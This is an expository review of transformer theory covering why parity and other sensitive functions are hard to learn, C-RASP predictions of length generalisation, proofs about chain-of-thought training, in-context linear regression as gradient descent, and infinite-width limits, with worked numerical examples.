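Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer using either of two idealised forms of attention can compute parity at every input length. One of his arguments is that, in a transformer without normalisation, flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. For example, a head that attends equally to 100 bits outputs 0.50 if 50 of them are ones, and 0.51 if 51 are.

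Normalisation removes this limit, because dividing a small vector by its size can enlarge a tiny difference. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used normalisation in a transformer whose weights they set by hand to compute parity. They also found that gradient descent did not reach such a solution in practice, and that a small change to one particular weight greatly increased the loss.

Neither result accounts for what transformers learn. The hand-built weights suggest that parity should be learnable, while Hahn's bound suggests that even reporting the first bit of a string should be hard, since that bit also has an influence of order $1/n$ on the output. Yet transformers learn to report the first bit well. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difference to how strongly a function depends on its input.

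The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of single bits whose flip would change the answer. Averaging over all strings of length $n$ gives the average sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity on 100 bits is 100. For the first bit it is 1. Majority, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, is sensitive only near a tie. With 50 ones, flipping any of the 50 zeros changes the answer, and with 51 ones, flipping any of the 51 ones does. About 7.96% of all strings have 50 ones and 7.80% have 51, so the average sensitivity is 50 × 0.0796 + 51 × 0.0780, or about 8. It grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

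### Why sensitive functions need sharp minima

Suppose that for strings of 100 bits, the input to a network's layer normalisation is (0.01, −0.01) when the string is even and (−0.01, 0.01) when it is odd. The normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the answer is easy to read off. Now add 0.03 to the first entry, as a slightly wrong bias would. The vectors become (0.04, −0.01) and (0.02, 0.01), and normalisation turns both into (1, −1), which erases the difference between even and odd strings. With 10,000 bits the entries would be about 0.0001, and an error of 0.0003 would have the same effect.

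Hahn and Rofin proved that something like this must happen in every transformer that computes a sensitive function. Let $B(x)$ be the blow-up on input $x$, which is the product over the layers of one plus the largest factor by which normalisation multiplies a vector there. Then

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, so on longer inputs either the weights or the blow-up must grow. For majority and the first bit it doesn't grow.

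A large blow-up makes the solution fragile. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin use the average squared change in the output when all the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho} \left( T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \right)^2$$

They proved that if the network answers with +1 or −1 and its width $d$ is more than 12 times its number of layers $L$, then

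$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1 in a wide network, the same error as a network that always answers 0. The length goes to infinity before the perturbation goes to zero, so any error in the weights, however small, ruins the answers on long enough inputs. A network that has almost reached the exact solution therefore works only up to some length, which explains why parity doesn't carry over to longer strings. For majority, the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the minima are sharp or flat.

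Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For the other three functions (majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits), the sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When they trained networks on 25-bit parity, the sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

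The theorem describes the solutions, not the path training takes, so it explains the failure only if training tends to avoid sharp minima, and there is some evidence that it does. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the networks behaved like functions of lower sensitivity than the true ones, and fitting these simpler functions led to flatter minima. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar link between low sensitivity and flat minima for functions whose inputs are not bits.

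The difficulty disappears if the model is allowed to write intermediate tokens. It can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new token then depends on only two earlier ones. In Hahn and Rofin's test, the minima for this version stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. The TC0 bound does not predict this benefit, because it allows parity to be computed in a single step, without intermediate tokens.

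### The volume of weights that compute parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. They proved that for almost all weights, a transformer of width $d$ with $L$ layers has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of length $n$ at which no single flip changes the answer, once $n$ is large enough. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it on arbitrarily long inputs therefore have volume zero, and a random start misses them. This is a real bias of transformers and not a property of functions in general, since a function chosen by coin flips has no such strings with a probability of about 37%.

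However, the first-bit function has no such strings either, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore rules it out too, even though Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. These results are compatible because the theorem applies only when $n$ is large enough. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is about 59, and $n^{59}$ exceeds the number of strings of length $n$ until $n$ reaches about 530. Below that length, the volume argument does not distinguish parity from the first-bit function.

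The result also assumes that the normalisation step divides by exactly the standard deviation, without the small constant $\varepsilon$ that real code adds. Kövér and colleagues proved that with any positive $\varepsilon$, no fixed weights can compute any non-constant function at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence. This excludes even majority, which transformers learn well. Theorems about unlimited length rule out too much to predict success or failure at practical lengths, so the support for the sensitivity account comes largely from the experiments.

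### Programs that predict length generalisation

Length generalisation is the ability of a network trained on short inputs to be right on longer ones too. Transformers manage this on some tasks and not on others, and sensitivity doesn't explain every case. One approach is to describe each task by a program. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that transformers generalise in length on exactly the tasks that simple programs can solve in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language. The restriction matters because full RASP has a simple program for parity and allows calculations with positions that real transformers can't do. But nobody had completely defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

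Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about a more precise language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far at which a condition holds, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". The program for majority has three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{ones}(i) &= \#\{\, j \le i : x_j = 1 \,\} \\ \mathrm{zeros}(i) &= \#\{\, j \le i : x_j = 0 \,\} \\ \mathrm{answer}(i) &= \left[\, \mathrm{zeros}(i) + 1 \le \mathrm{ones}(i) \,\right] \end{aligned}$$

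On 10110 the counts at the last position are 3 and 2, so the answer is yes.

An extended version also lets programs look a fixed distance back and use the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number. A program can then tell whether a string made up only of a's has even length by checking whether its last position is even. It still can't compute parity, which means checking whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's.

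The theorem concerns an idealised learner, and its proof runs as follows.

1. For each window size $n$, the learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input of length up to $n/2$. It picks one that is nearly the simplest, according to a penalty on layers, heads, precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions.
2. If the task has a program in the extended language, the penalty stays below some fixed limit for all $n$. The chosen transformers may all be different, but they implement only finitely many different algorithms.
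3. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long. After it has discarded the last one, every transformer it picks is right on the whole window.

The proof gives no estimate of how long the training inputs must be. Real training also doesn't use every short input or minimise this penalty.

Huang, Yang and colleagues show that a task has no program by measuring how much information about the first half of an input is needed to work out the output on the second half. If a task has a program, about $\log N$ bits are enough for an input of length $2N$. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits needs all $N$, so it has no program. Adding numbers of arbitrary length has no program either.

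They then trained transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on 101 to 150. These are some of the tasks whose status they could prove:

| Task | Program in extended C-RASP | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Yes |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | No |
| Add two numbers | No | No |
| Several majority tasks, interleaved | Yes | Yes |
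| Check that a string of a's has even length | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | No | No |
| Check that the last symbol other than "e" is "b" | No | No |

The last of these is surprising because the task looks easy. It requires finding the most recent relevant symbol, however far back it is, and counting doesn't help with that. The researchers tested eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none, and the networks generalised on the 13 but not on the four. Circuit classes predicted the results much less well, since all these tasks are in TC0. The researchers chose the training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, so the successes show that ordinary training can find a solution that generalises, but not that a typical run will.

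C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for C\*-RASP, which can also test whether two symbols match without having memorised them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that the guarantees for both languages depend on an idealised learner.

### Proofs that gradient descent finds a solution

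To prove that gradient descent reaches a solution, theorists must follow the weights through training, which they have done only for very simple networks. Earlier theorems showed that transformers can learn parity and linear regression with a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first such proof for a task believed to lie outside TC0: tracking a state through a series of permutations.

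A prompt in the task is a chain of clauses such as $b = g_1(a)$ and $c = g_2(b)$, followed by the value of $a$. The model has to write the value of $b$, then the value of $c$, and so on. At each step, attention must find the current value and the clause for the next variable, and the MLP must apply the action in that clause.

How far the solution generalises depends on the actions. If they are like rotations of a dial, where exactly one rotation takes a given position to another, a model trained on chains of one and two steps can solve much longer ones. The proof guarantees lengths of order $d^{c}$, where $d$ is now the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is some constant between 0 and 1. If the actions are all the permutations of the values, the proof guarantees only that the solvable length doubles. But the model can then label chains of the new length with its own answers, train on them, and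 double the length again, going from 2 steps to 1,024 in nine doublings.

Huang, Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors, which are irrelevant clauses that happen to give the right next value. Attending to them does no harm on short chains, so training puts less pressure on attention to be precise. On longer chains, the distractors dilute attention. This can't be the whole explanation, because with $n$ possible values, a random clause gives the right next value with probability $1/n$ in both cases. Still, the difference appeared in their experiments, where accuracy on much longer chains was near-perfect for rotations of six values and poor for permutations of five. Training the model on its own answers closed the gap.

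The proof makes strong assumptions:

- In the data, the chains are random, no variable occurs twice, and every clause has the same five slots. During the first stages of training the model always sees the correct earlier answers. The vocabulary grows without limit, while the number of values in the permutation task grows only like $\log\log d / \log\log\log d$. If the hidden constant were 1, having five values would take a vocabulary of about $10^{140{,}000}$ tokens.
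- The architecture is one attention head followed by one MLP with a smoothed ReLU, without position vectors, normalisation or a residual stream. The embeddings of different tokens are orthogonal. The attention matrix consists of 25 blocks, and the researchers fix 23 of them at zero, which tells the network which slots to compare.
- The optimiser is plain gradient descent on the exact average loss, with small steps. It first trains the MLP with attention frozen, and then trains attention with the MLP frozen.

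The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can learn to carry out a sequential computation from worked examples if the design and curriculum fit the task. It does not establish whether language models learn their chains of thought in a similar way.

### Tests on pretrained language models

All this work concerns toy tasks and tiny networks, so its results may not carry over to language models. Language models are far larger, and training on trillions of tokens might give them abilities that a network trained from scratch on one task lacks. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the predictions of C-RASP hold for language models, using copying and lookup tasks. In a lookup task, the model has to find a given token in a string and report the token to its right or left. If the given token occurs several times, the prompt specifies whether to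 use the first or the last occurrence.

C-RASP has programs for lookup when the token occurs once and for lookup at the first occurrence, but not at the last. This holds whether the answer is to the left or the right of the token. C-RASP also has programs for copying strings without repeats, forwards or backwards, but not for copying strings with repeats.

Veitsman and colleagues first gave these tasks as prompts to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models from 2024 with up to 70 billion weights, using strings of up to 50 symbols. The results did not follow the theory. Every model was better at looking right than left and at copying forwards than backwards. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but did badly at finding the first occurrence, although C-RASP does have a program for that task. The copying result does not clearly contradict the theory, because strings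 of 50 symbols are short compared with the text these models were trained on.

The models sometimes made mistakes when the researchers asked them to copy longer texts, which were paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled pseudo-Latin. The mistakes almost always began after a token that appears more than once in the paragraph, followed by different tokens. An induction head can't determine which of these comes next by matching the current token alone. This supports the proposed mechanism, but almost any method of copying would be more prone to error at these places. The models made no mistakes when they copied passages from recent scientific papers, where the meaning helps.

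Fine-tuning gave the clearest result. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. It kept perfect accuracy on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on all four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

Pretraining seems to have caused this difference between forward and backward copying by strengthening some attention heads more than others. Forward copying relies on induction heads, while backward copying relies on heads that attend to the matching token and retrieve information about the token before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and disabling the other heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the heads it relies on.

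The fine-tuning experiment used only one model, and the researchers counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. The guarantee behind the predictions covers only transformers with absolute position vectors or no position encoding. Most recent models use rotary encodings, which build position into the attention scores, and for these the evidence that C-RASP predicts length generalisation is purely experimental.

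## Solvable models of learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task after training, from examples in its prompt. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", it continues with "dog", although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to study in ordinary text, because the model may be recognising a task that appeared often in its training data. Theorists therefore study it using linear regression, for which they can solve small versions of the transformer exactly.

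The best-known result from these solvable models is that an attention layer can learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. The evidence is strongest that a layer can compute this, weaker that training finds this solution, and weakest that a particular trained model uses it.

### Linear regression as a prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the setting. Each prompt lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow one rule, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and ends with a new input $x_{\text{query}}$, for which the model must predict $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Each $x_i$ and the hidden vector $w$ consist of 20 random numbers. The vector $w$ changes from one prompt to the next, so the network's weights can't store it and the model has to work it out from the pairs.

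Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights from scratch on 32 million of these prompts, without any text. They measured its squared error on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. The standard method, least squares, picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the pairs, and it finds $w$ exactly after 20 pairs. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40.

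Memorisation can't explain these numbers, because even the closest of the 32 million vectors $w$ from training would give an error of about 0.2. The same type of network also learned to fit small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt, and it beat the standard fitting algorithms on the trees. So the trained network carries out some general procedure, but we can't tell which one from the errors alone, since many procedures give nearly the same answers.

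### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a candidate. Suppose someone fits $w$ to $N$ pairs by gradient descent on the average squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{y} = w \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

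The formula on the right has the form of an attention head without the softmax, which theorists call linear attention. The key of each pair is $x_i$, its value is $y_i$, the query is $x_{\text{query}}$, and the output matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$. The construction assumes that each token already holds both an $x$ and its $y$.

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule $y = 2x$. The average of $y_i x_i$ is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so a step of 0.4 moves $w$ from 0 to 2, and the prediction for the query 3 is 6, which is correct. The attention head computes the same number in a different order. Its scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6. With a step of 0.2, $w$ only reaches 1 and the prediction is 3.

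More layers can take more steps. In the full construction the value is $-y_i$, so the layer subtracts from each $y$ the part that the new $w$ already explains. With a step of 0.2, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer then adds 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to $w$, and the prediction rises from 3 to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error. (The sums must leave out the query's own token, which has no true $y$, and a last multiplication by −1 restores the sign of the prediction.)

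This proves that suitable weights exist, which is a fairly weak result. Any linear attention head computes

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big( \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \Big)\, q$$

so any such head can be read as building a matrix from the prompt and applying it to the query. The matrix is a gradient step only if the keys are the inputs and the values are the prediction errors. Whether that is so depends on the trained weights.

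### What training converges to

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten input-output pairs with ten-dimensional inputs. The layer's predictions matched those of one gradient descent step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched weights built by hand to carry out that step, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer's predictions and those of the gradient step worsened together.

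Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each layer:

$$x \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough to be stable in the directions where they vary most makes slow progress in the rest. If $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the change turns them into 0.25 and about 0.09. Their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, so a single step size suits both directions better. Training thus produced a better algorithm than the one the researchers had started from.

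Two papers from 2023 replaced part of this experiment with proofs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the single linear layer with the lowest possible loss takes one preconditioned gradient step, which means that the step size can differ between directions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training reaches this layer. The trained layer fits $w$ to the prompt in a single step,

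$$w = \Gamma^{-1}\, \overline{yx}, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N}$$

and answers with $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Here $\overline{yx}$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the $M$ pairs in the new prompt, $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in training, and $N$ is the number of pairs in each training prompt.

In one dimension, $\Gamma$ is $\lambda(1 + 2/N)$, where $\lambda$ is the average of $x^2$ in training, and the step size is $1/\Gamma$. Let $\lambda$ be 2.5, which is also the average of $x^2$ in the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Given these pairs and the query 3, a layer trained on very long prompts has a step of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and outputs the correct answer, 6. A layer trained on prompts of two pairs has a step of 1/5 = 0.2 and outputs 3. The smaller step is the best choice for such short prompts because the average of $x^2$ over two random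 inputs varies a lot, and a larger step would overshoot badly whenever that average was high.

But the layer keeps this step when the prompts get longer. If it was trained on prompts with two pairs and is then given a million, it still predicts about half the correct value. In general, Zhang and colleagues found that the extra error is of order $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $M$ is the number of examples in the user's prompt and $N$ is the number in each training prompt. The $1/N^2$ term remains however many examples the user supplies.

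The layer also fails when the scale of the inputs changes. Suppose the step is 0.4 and the prompt contains (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule with inputs twice as large. The average of $y_i x_i$ is now 20, so $w$ becomes 8 and the prediction for the query 3 is 24. Least squares would divide by the average of $x^2$ in this prompt, 10, and find $w = 2$. A single linear layer can't do that division, and Zhang and colleagues proved that training it on inputs from many different distributions doesn't fix this. Changes to the labels matter much less. If the $y$'s are noisy, or not even a linear function of the $x$'s, the layer still comes close to the best linear fit if the prompts are long.

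These proofs cover a network with one layer and no softmax or MLP, trained on infinitely many prompts in infinitely small steps from starting weights of a special form. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues could identify the best weights only after requiring most of them to be zero and the rest to form symmetric matrices. For deeper networks, they proved that certain critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, correspond to several preconditioned steps of gradient descent. A critical point need not be a minimum, although the loss at these points was close to zero in their experiments with three layers.

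With 20 dimensions and 40 pairs in both training and test prompts, the formula gives an error of about 0.34 for one step, far above the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues observed for their transformer. A 12-layer network may take many steps or use a different method. Zhang and colleagues trained large transformers with the standard nonlinear parts and found them more robust to changes in the inputs than the linear layer, so these networks probably learned more than one fixed step.

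The softmax is another obstacle, because von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax layer could not match a gradient step. For small scores, $e^s$ is about $1 + s$, so the softmax weights contain the linear score plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can approximately subtract. Networks with softmax and normalisation learned the task but resembled gradient descent less closely than the linear networks did. According to Lu, Letey and colleagues in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), there was still no consensus by early 2025 on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear regression.

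### Recognising old tasks or solving new ones

In the proofs so far, every training prompt has a new $w$. A real collection of text contains a limited number of tasks, many of them repeated, so a model could do well in training by learning those tasks instead of learning to infer new ones from the examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues worked out when a linear attention layer does each.

The $k$ task vectors are drawn once, and each of $n$ training prompts uses one of them at random. After training, the layer is tested on both the old tasks and new ones. If it does well on the old tasks but poorly on the new ones, it has memorised. With one more simplification, the prediction becomes linear in a single matrix of $d(d+1)$ trainable numbers, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. Training is then itself a regression problem with an explicit solution, and random matrix theory gives its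 average error as $d$ goes to infinity. The limit is informative only if $n$ grows like $d^2$, as the number of trainable entries does, while $k$ and the number of pairs in a prompt grow like $d$.

The exact curves contain a sharp transition as the number of training tasks grows relative to $d$, from a layer that tends to memorise those tasks to one that solves new ones. The required number of tasks grows with $d$ partly because a single linear layer can't store a list of tasks but can learn which directions they span. Ten tasks in 20 dimensions span only ten directions. Training on them doesn't teach the layer to use the other ten, which on average hold half of the squared length of a new task vector.

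As the number of training prompts grows, the error on new tasks falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Longer prompts can also increase the error. Lu and colleagues found the same scaling with $d$ in experiments with full transformers, so this prediction still holds when the softmax and the MLPs are included.

The theory was meant to explain an earlier experiment. Raventós and colleagues had trained full transformers on regression with a limited set of tasks and found a threshold. Below it, the model behaved like a statistician who knows the list of training tasks and only asks which of them fits the prompt. If the list contained slopes 2 and 5, and a prompt followed the rule $y = 3x$ with a little noise, such a model would settle on slope 2 and answer about 6 for the query 3, where the right answer is 9. Above the threshold the model came close to ridge regression,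 a version of least squares that favours small weights. (Garg and colleagues' transformer was already above any such threshold with 10,000 task vectors in 20 dimensions, where its error was similar to that with 32 million.)

*Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many examples it takes to learn an attention matrix. It assumes that a network of attention layers generates the data, and computes the lowest error any learner could reach without knowing that network's weights. Earlier theories of this type required query and key matrices much narrower than the residual stream, but this one allows them to be about as wide. The number of examples needed is again of order $d^2$, or about 17 million for a width of 4,096. In some cases the error changes abruptly as the amount of data grows. In experiments, an averaged form of gradient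 descent came close to the lowest possible error.

Boncoraglio and colleagues derived their main formula by the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They also take the tokens to be random Gaussian vectors and set the query and key matrices equal. The result gives a limit on what an attention layer can learn from data but does not describe how attention changes during training.

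### The order in which attention and output learn

The gradient-descent construction needs each $x$ and its $y$ in one token, but in ordinary text they are separate. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, and it learned to handle them by itself. The first layer came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token, apparently to combine each $x$ with its $y$, and the error dropped to that of one gradient step only after this happened. The two layers matched only one step because the first was used for copying. Training worked only when the first layer had a softmax.

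An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, has a similar first stage. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues studied how such heads form by training small transformers on data that combined general bigram statistics with pairs that the model could only look up in the prompt. The models learned the bigram statistics first and the induction head more slowly. Bietti and colleagues also showed that training can build the head in stages, updating the output matrix first and then the key matrices.

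Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a proof of why the output should come first in a much simpler task. The network reads a string of any length and must decide whether it contains a certain letter $s$, which it has to discover from labelled strings. It has one softmax head, which puts a total weight $\gamma_i$ on letter $i$, and the output is

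$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

where $\beta_i$ is the output weight of letter $i$. In the ideal solution $\beta_s$ is 2, the other output weights are 0, and attention goes entirely to $s$ wherever it occurs. The output is then +1 for strings with $s$ and −1 for the rest.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention score of letter $i$. The derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i \Big( \beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j \Big)$$

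If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero, because the $\gamma$'s sum to one. Moving attention from one letter to another then changes nothing, so gradient descent leaves it where it is. The output weights can learn without focused attention, since $s$ makes up a larger share of the strings that contain it than of those that don't. Once $\beta_s$ differs clearly from the other output weights, attending more to $s$ reduces the loss.

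Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a model can learn the task to any accuracy with one gradient step on the output weights, then one on the attention scores, then further training of the output weights. If a single attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, no later training of the output weights can recover the lost accuracy for at least one letter. Training only the output weights or only the attention scores also fails.

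In their experiment closest to an induction head, the network had to look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, in prompts drawn from 50 symbols. Training attention alone gave 2% accuracy, the same as guessing. Training only the output gave 16%, and training attention first gave 26%. Training the output, then attention, then the output again reached 100%, as did ordinary joint training. But the researchers had fixed the first layer so that it always attended to the previous token, so the experiment tests how the matching head learns once a previous-token head exists, not how the two form together.

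The order of learning isn't a general law either. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads with random starting weights to detect strings that contain two given letters. Training attention alone reached 94% accuracy, about the same as the three phases (93%), while joint training reached 99%. A likely reason is that with several heads, some output weights already favour a target letter by chance, so attention gets a useful gradient from the start. A large model has thousands of heads, so we can infer little from the proof about the order in which it learns. The mechanism may still help explain why transformers often learn a skill abruptly, since accuracy in these tasks rises only when attention begins to concentrate.

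### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn from examples by similar means, but they tested only small transformers on simple regression, and expected their findings to explain just a limited part of a complex process. Dai and colleagues went further in 2022 and interpreted in-context learning in large language models as a hidden form of fine-tuning, in which attention performs gradient descent on the examples. Some similarity follows from the algebra alone, since every linear attention head applies a matrix that it builds from the prompt. In 2023, Shen and colleagues put the obvious doubt into a title, *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?*

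Min and colleagues (2022) found that altering the labels of the examples in a prompt does not drastically harm a language model's performance, as Zhang and colleagues report. This is evidence against the idea, because gradient descent from $w = 0$ should do badly with altered labels. If the labels are +1 or −1 at random, the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to zero, and the step barely changes $w$. Min and colleagues argued that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the sequence is laid out. On that account, the model uses the examples to select a task it learned in training, much as a network below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues does.

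The gradient descent hypothesis could still be compatible with the evidence about labels, because a pretrained model need not start from zero. Suppose it begins with the right rule, $w = 2$, and takes a small step of 0.04. Swapping the labels of (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives (1, 4) and (2, 2), which moves $w$ only to 1.96, so the prediction for the query 3 falls only from 6 to 5.88. Starting from zero with a step of 0.4, the same swap would give 4.8. But with the small step, the examples contribute very little, and nearly all of the prediction comes from pretraining. If the starting point and step size can be chosen freely, gradient descent can also fit almost any result of this kind.

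A fairer test would use a task that the model can't have met before, so that only the labels reveal the rule. The hypothesis then makes a prediction about amounts. In a single linear layer, raising one label by $\Delta$ should raise the prediction by

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\, \Delta\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

In the example with a step of 0.4, changing the pair (1, 2) to (1, 3) should raise the answer from 6 to 6.6. To test this in a language model, researchers would have to find the vectors that correspond to $x_i$ and the heads that carry the prediction errors, change them, and see whether the answer changes by the predicted amount.

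Veitsman and colleagues ran a cruder test of this type when they disabled induction heads, and the result is direct evidence that a language model uses these heads to learn from its prompt. The comparable evidence for gradient descent comes from networks trained only on regression.

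## Letting width, depth or the number of tokens grow without bound

Lu and colleagues could calculate the exact errors of their attention layer only because they let the dimension of the inputs go to infinity. Theorists do the same with larger networks, letting the width, the number of layers or the number of tokens grow without bound. This makes a network easier to describe, because an average over many random weights is nearly certain even though the individual weights vary. In 100 coin tosses, the share of heads is typically about 5 percentage points from a half, while in a million tosses it is typically only about 0.05 percentage points from a half.

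*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such limits with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes a finite amount of gas. Many theorists assume that a practical network is likewise a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. The paper calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has proved it or stated it precisely. If finite size gave networks a general advantage that nothing else could provide, the hypothesis would be false.

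### Frozen and learned features

What happens as the width grows depends on how the initial weights and the learning rates change with it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has $n$ hidden neurons and no nonlinearity:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k\, u_k\, x$$

The hidden values $u_k x$ are the network's features, and the last layer computes the output from them. Let $x = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$. In standard practice, each $u_k$ starts at a typical size of 1 and each $v_k$ at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, so the output has a typical size of 1.

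A step of gradient descent adds $\eta_v \theta u_k$ to $v_k$ and $\eta_u \theta v_k$ to $u_k$. Here $\eta_v$ and $\eta_u$ are the learning rates, and $\theta$ is a number of ordinary size that depends on the error. Apart from a much smaller term, the output changes by

$$\Delta f \approx \theta \Big( \eta_v \sum_k u_k^2 + \eta_u \sum_k v_k^2 \Big)$$

Since $\sum_k u_k^2$ is very close to $n$, the effect of each choice is easy to work out:

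| Initial size of $v_k$ | $\eta_v$ | $\eta_u$ | Change in each hidden value | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 0.01 θ | 10,000 θ |
| 0.01 | 1/n | 1/n | about 0.000001 θ | θ |
| 0.0001 | 1/n | n | about θ | 2 θ |

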